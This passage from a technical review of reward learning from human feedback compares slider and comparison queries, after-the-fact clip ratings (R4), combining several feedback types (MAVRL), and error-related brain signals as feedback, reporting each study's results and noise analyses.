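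However, people rated the slider 3.6 out of 5 for ease of use, compared with 4.6 for the simple choice. They were also not significantly happier with the robot's final behaviour with the slider (4.5 against 4.2). Both scores are near the top of the scale, so this task may have been too easy to show a difference.

The slider was also much more precise than people's answers. It moved in steps of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, but in a pilot with three people, a noise level (standard deviation) of 0.35 fitted their answers best. Some of that noise may come from a mismatch between the model and what people really wanted. Wilde and colleagues used a noise level of 0.1 for their main simulations. When they raised it to 0.3, the slider still helped, but the robot learned less from either kind of question.

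Slider answers also predicted new answers better when the questions were selected for how informative the answers would be than when they were chosen at random. A live system could choose which moments to ask about, though not what the agent has just done. However the questions are chosen, a comparison takes longer than a live rating because the person has to watch two clips for each answer.

### Rating whole clips afterwards

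*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* describes R4, a method that learns from ratings of recorded clips. Its eight human participants could replay a clip, skip it if they were unsure, and add a new lowest rating if they saw something worse than before. They could also choose how many rating levels to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. These options remove the time pressure and some of the guessing.

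On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their workload at 2.05 on average and how hurried they felt at 1.71. These scores exclude the first three participants, who never received the questionnaire. They show that the task was easy, but not whether it was easier than live rating, because nobody rated live for comparison.

To learn from such personal scales, R4 takes one clip from each rating level and adds up the rewards its model predicts for each clip. It then ranks the totals and penalises differences between each clip's rank $\hat R$ and its rating $c$:

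$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat R_i - c_i\right)^2$$

If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 but the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. Only the order of the totals matters, so clips with the same rating can have different predicted rewards.

In the R4 paper's simulated test of noise, a share of the ratings was moved up or down one level in a task of balancing a jointed pole. With 80% of the ratings wrong, R4 did about as well as an older rating method with 10% wrong. But an error of one level never gives the worst behaviour the best rating, as a lapse of attention could. According to a mathematical analysis in the same paper, R4 learns the right order if better clips get higher ratings on average, however often single ratings are wrong. It would still learn the wrong order from someone who always marks down a good move.

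Rating clips afterwards is slow. Someone who completed both of the study's tasks in an hour would have rated 274 clips, or fewer than five a minute, whereas GUIDE records 120 ratings a minute. The difference in useful information may be much smaller, since those 120 ratings may be equivalent to only about six independent ones. A more serious drawback is that a single rating covers up to 200 steps, and the learning algorithm has to infer which of them led to it. The agent also can't adjust its behavior until the person has finished watching.

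### Mixing kinds of feedback

If each kind of feedback goes wrong in its own way, combining them might cancel some of the errors. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, combine ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and stop signals, which an evaluator gives when the agent's behaviour is no longer acceptable. For each type $m$, they specify how likely a person would be to give the observed feedback $D^{(m)}$ if the true reward function were $R$. They then multiply these probabilities:

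$$p(R \mid D) \propto p(R)\prod_m p\!\left(D^{(m)} \mid R\right)$$

Nobody has to decide by hand how much a demonstration is worth compared with a rating. But the answer depends on how noisy the model assumes each type to be. Baur and colleagues therefore made one type at a time less reliable than the model assumed, using only simulated feedback. In a grid task with a cliff, the results were as follows, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is nearly optimal:

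| Corrupted type | That type alone, before and after | All four types, after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 59, then 47 | 90 |
| Demonstrations | 80, then 15 | 38 |
| Ratings | 41, then 30 | 100 |
| Stop signals | 84, then 29 | 100 |

The mix scored 100 before any corruption, so noisy ratings did not lower its score. It probably hardly needed them, since a demonstration and stop signals alone scored 99 on the same task. Good feedback of another kind can evidently replace poor ratings, but it does not correct them. Demonstrations are a weak point because the model relies on them heavily.

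Using more kinds of feedback also meant using more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues held the total constant, mixing types still matched or beat the best single type in tasks with continuous measurements, such as landing a spacecraft, but in the grid tasks a single informative type often did better than a mix. They measured the total in pieces of feedback rather than in the evaluator's time, and a demonstration usually takes far longer than pressing a stop button.

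The simulated errors also occurred independently in each type of feedback. A real person who thinks that backing out of a dead end is a mistake would probably rate it badly, stop the agent for doing it and avoid it in a demonstration, so the same error would appear in every type.

### Reading errors from brain signals

The most radical option is to read feedback from evaluators' brain activity instead of asking them for it. When people see a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, called an error-related potential, which electrodes on the scalp can detect. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, argues that using these signals as feedback would spare evaluators the mental effort and interruption of pressing buttons or labelling clips.

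Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used recordings from 12 people to train a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles. A neural network called a decoder estimated the probability $p_t$ that the person had seen an error. The agent's reward was

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{env}} + \alpha\,(0.5 - p_t)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the brain signal. Without it, the agent succeeded in 22% of attempts. The success rate rose to 37% at a weight of 0.3 but fell to 14% at 0.5, where the arm also had the fewest collisions. The researchers think a high weight amplified the decoder's noise and made the robot too cautious. Results varied so much within each condition that 0.3 may not really be the best weight.

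The recordings of the 12 people came from a public dataset, made while they watched a different robot, and the software replayed them during training. The signals could help only if error recordings coincided with the simulated arm's mistakes, so a programmed rule presumably matched them. If so, the rule determined which actions counted as mistakes, and the recordings added realistic decoding noise. The experiment tests whether an agent can learn from such noisy signals, not whether the brain responses of people watching it learn would be accurate feedback.

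Decoding avoids the noise of button presses but introduces its own errors. Kim reports that some decoders were barely more accurate than chance, and that agents generally performed better with more accurate decoders. If a decoder were right only 60% of the time, the learner would need about 65 independent readings of each move, the same number as for any feedback that is wrong 40% of the time.

Kim uses $1 - p_t$ as the reward instead of $0.5 - p_t$, so the agent receives 0.5 at every step even when the decoder can't distinguish errors from correct actions ($p_t = 0.5$). Like a generous evaluator's offset, this can reward an agent for taking longer.

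Reading feedback from brain signals should reduce the delay caused by moving a hand, but it doesn't prevent lapses of attention. An evaluator whose mind has wandered produces no error response when the agent makes a mistake. The decoder would normally classify the missing response as "no error", and the agent would receive a small reward for its mistake.
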